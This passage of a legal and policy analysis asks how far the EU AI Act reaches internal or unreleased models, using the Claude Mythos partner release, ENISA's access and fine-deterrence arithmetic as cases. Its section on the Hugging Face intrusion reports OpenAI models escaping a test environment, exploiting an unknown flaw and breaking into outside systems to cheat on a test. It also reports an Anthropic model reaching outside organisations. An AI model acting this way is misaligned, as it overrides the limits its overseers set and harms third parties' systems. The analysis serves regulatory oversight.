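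Recital 97 exempts models used purely internally if the use is not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits that exemption to models without systemic risk, which would bring many of the most powerful internal models under the Act even if staff used them only for routine work. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not repeat this limit in their list of examples, so it is unclear how far the Commission would rely on it.

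Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reaches a similar result by another route:

1. To do useful work, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface. With these additions it becomes part of an AI system.
2. A company puts that system into service when it first uses it for its own purposes in the EU.
3. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market.

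He adds that any other result would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not those built on its most capable models.

The main obstacle to applying the Act to unreleased models is Article 2(6), which excludes AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company whose model helps design its next model might claim this exclusion. Pistillo argues that the Act treats product-oriented research differently from scientific research, and he bases the distinction on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while improving a production process counts as product research. By analogy, a model that speeds up a commercial laboratory's product development would not qualify for the exclusion. But he notes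 that other scholars compare the Act with EU data protection law, which counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific.

The route through AI systems also requires the company to use the system in the EU. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a summary of the memorandum, suggests that the Act might still apply if a foreign developer gives the system's output to staff in Europe. If all the staff and their work are in California, it is difficult to see how the Act applies. Pistillo himself calls the treatment of internal use an open question. His argument is coherent, but its most important step relies on a recital.

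### Claude Mythos and release to selected partners

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws, but did not release it to the public. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, names Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among the organisations that received access under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

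EU officials spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, while the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. In June, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two began discussing how to secure it. By September, five months after the first announcement, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra faster, within about a week, but this too was after the model's release.

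The legal position depends on whether Anthropic had placed Mythos on the EU market. It could have done so without offering the model to the public. The European Commission's examples of placement include making a model available through an API and copying it onto a customer's own computers. Supplying a single business customer in the EU could be enough. Several of the partners have large European operations, but it is unclear whether any of them used Mythos there. If all of them used it only in the United States, Anthropic had probably not placed it on the EU market. Supplying ENISA purely for testing would probably not change that, because it is hardly a commercial activity.

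Officials' statements sometimes did not address models that a company keeps off the EU market. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members of the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August to operate in the EU. She also spoke of the precautions she hoped Anthropic would take if it released Mythos to the general public. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying that access to models, where necessary, would "become mandatory" from August. Both officials' statements are accurate for models on the EU market.

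From April to July, the Commission could not compel access even to a model on general sale, because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. The wait in those months was due more to the Act's timetable than to its focus on released models. From August, the Commission could have demanded access to Mythos if Anthropic had placed it on the EU market and the conditions for an evaluation had been met. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement with ENISA.

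ENISA's tests seem to rest on Anthropic's agreement, because ENISA has no right of its own to demand access. Article 92 gives that power to the Commission and the experts it appoints. The Next Web presents ENISA's access as an example of regulators using Article 55, but that article contains the providers' duties.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, to cheat on a test they were taking. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models escaped from a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems.

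Accounts differ on whether the models had been released. Stan calls one of them OpenAI's "flagship Sol", which suggests a product already on sale. The legal commentator Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says the models were part of internal testing and not intended for release. She also reports that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue, so at least one model was probably still in development then. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was testing Sol, with fewer safeguards than customers get, alongside an unreleased model.

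If Sol was on the EU market, the research exclusion in Article 2(8) should not apply to it. The exclusion covers testing before placement on the market, and the Commission treats later work on the same pre-trained model as part of one lifecycle. OpenAI would then have had to assess Sol's risks, secure the model and report incidents, including during internal tests. These duties could also apply to the second model if OpenAI built it from Sol's pre-training run.

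If the second model was new and OpenAI had no plan to release it, the Commission's case is much weaker. The Commission could argue that the escape was "testing in real world conditions", which the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover, because it involved Hugging Face's servers. That argument probably fails, because the Act uses the term for planned trials of AI systems outside a laboratory, and an escape is not planned. Other laws still apply, because Article 2(8) requires research to comply with the rest of EU law. Zhang observes that a person who did what the models did would have committed several crimes, but criminal law is harder to apply when no person intended the attack.

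| Model | Apparent release status | What the Commission could compel before 2 August 2026 | What it can compel since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Selected partners only | Nothing | Documents and access, if Anthropic placed it on the EU market |
| Sol | On sale | Nothing | Documents, access and measures |
| OpenAI's second model | Unreleased | Nothing | Possibly nothing, unless OpenAI planned to release it in the EU or it counts as a version of Sol |

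The Commission probably cannot fine OpenAI for a breach that ended before its enforcement powers began in August, because EU law forbids retroactive penalties. A failure that continued afterwards, such as inadequate security in the test environment, would give the Commission a stronger case.

The Commission has acted as though the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's October requests also concerned an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. The requests do not settle the dispute among lawyers about the Act's reach, because a company may choose to answer questions that the Commission had no power to ask.

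### What a withdrawal can still achieve

Recalling a physical product, such as a toy train, can work because the company made a limited number and each return leaves one fewer in use. But a model is a file, so anyone who keeps one copy can use it to replace all the others.

| How the provider supplies the model | What a withdrawal can achieve | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's own servers | End almost all use within hours | Harm that users have already done |
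| On a few customers' computers | Require those customers to delete their copies | A copy that someone has leaked or hidden |
| As a public download | Remove the official source and discourage lawful businesses from using the model | Every copy already downloaded |

According to CEPS, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with more safeguards, the US government ordered the company to take both models offline worldwide. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025, Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights. Italy acted over data protection, but withdrawing a model with downloadable weights under the AI Act would face the same difficulty.

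Withdrawing downloadable weights would still have some value. Banks, hospitals and software companies would probably stop using a model that the Commission had declared unlawful, and cloud companies might refuse to host it. But people who want the model for attacks are the least likely to obey, and they are the main reason for withdrawing a model with dangerous cyber capabilities.

Withdrawing a model also cannot undo harm it has already caused, even if the model runs only on its developer's computers. OpenAI could delete both of the models that entered Hugging Face, but this would not reverse the intrusion.

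### Whether other controls fill the gap

Besides withdrawal, the Act relies on duties that apply before release. These are the most useful protection for downloadable models because the developer still controls every copy at that stage. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to assume that users will remove the safeguards, so it may have to leave out a dangerous capability or keep the model on its own servers. But the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and even under the Code of Practice the AI Office may see the full evidence only after release. This delay is tolerable for a hosted model, but thousands of people could already have a downloadable one by the time the Office learns of an unacceptable risk.

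Fines can influence that decision in advance. If money were the only consideration, a fine would deter a release when:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > extra profit from releasing the model

A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it sees a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €120 million. That would not deter it from skipping two months of safety work if launching earlier earned an extra €200 million. Companies also care about reputation and lawsuits, so the real deterrent is stronger. The deterrent is weakest for a foreign developer that gives its model away and has no income or property in the EU, because the Commission would struggle to collect even a small fine.

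An emergency order could in principle stop the first upload, if it came in time and the company obeyed it. Afterwards, the Commission could order the provider to remove its own download page, but the power applies to providers, not to everyone who has made a copy. Early duties, fines and emergency orders therefore work reasonably well together for a large company that sells access to hosted models, but they offer much less protection against a downloadable model from a developer beyond the Commission's practical reach.

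### Calls for change in 2026

European politicians responded to these episodes mainly by asking for access and stronger enforcement. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools, and asked that ENISA get access to Mythos, according to The Next Web. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Benifei also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Neither appeal proposed requiring the Commission's approval before a model is released.

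The Commission says publicly that the EU already has suitable laws. According to The Decoder, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that the situation "shows once again that the EU was right" to pass them. CEPS largely agrees about the legal text but is much less satisfied with enforcement. It wants the AI Office to be able to test cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on developers, and it proposes new duties for platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people download models. These duties would make dangerous files harder to find but would not stop people from sharing copies directly, as CEPS recognises when it describes how files spread through mirrors and torrents.

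Zhang sees a structural gap in the Act, because its duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and the models that escaped were still in testing. She expects regulators to develop the idea of a "quasi-provider", a company with duties during training and testing, and points to laws in two American states. California counts the compute used for later retraining towards its threshold, and Illinois lists development among the activities that trigger its rules. Pistillo notes that California also requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Zhang describes risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits under the two laws, but no requirement to get an authority's consent before release.
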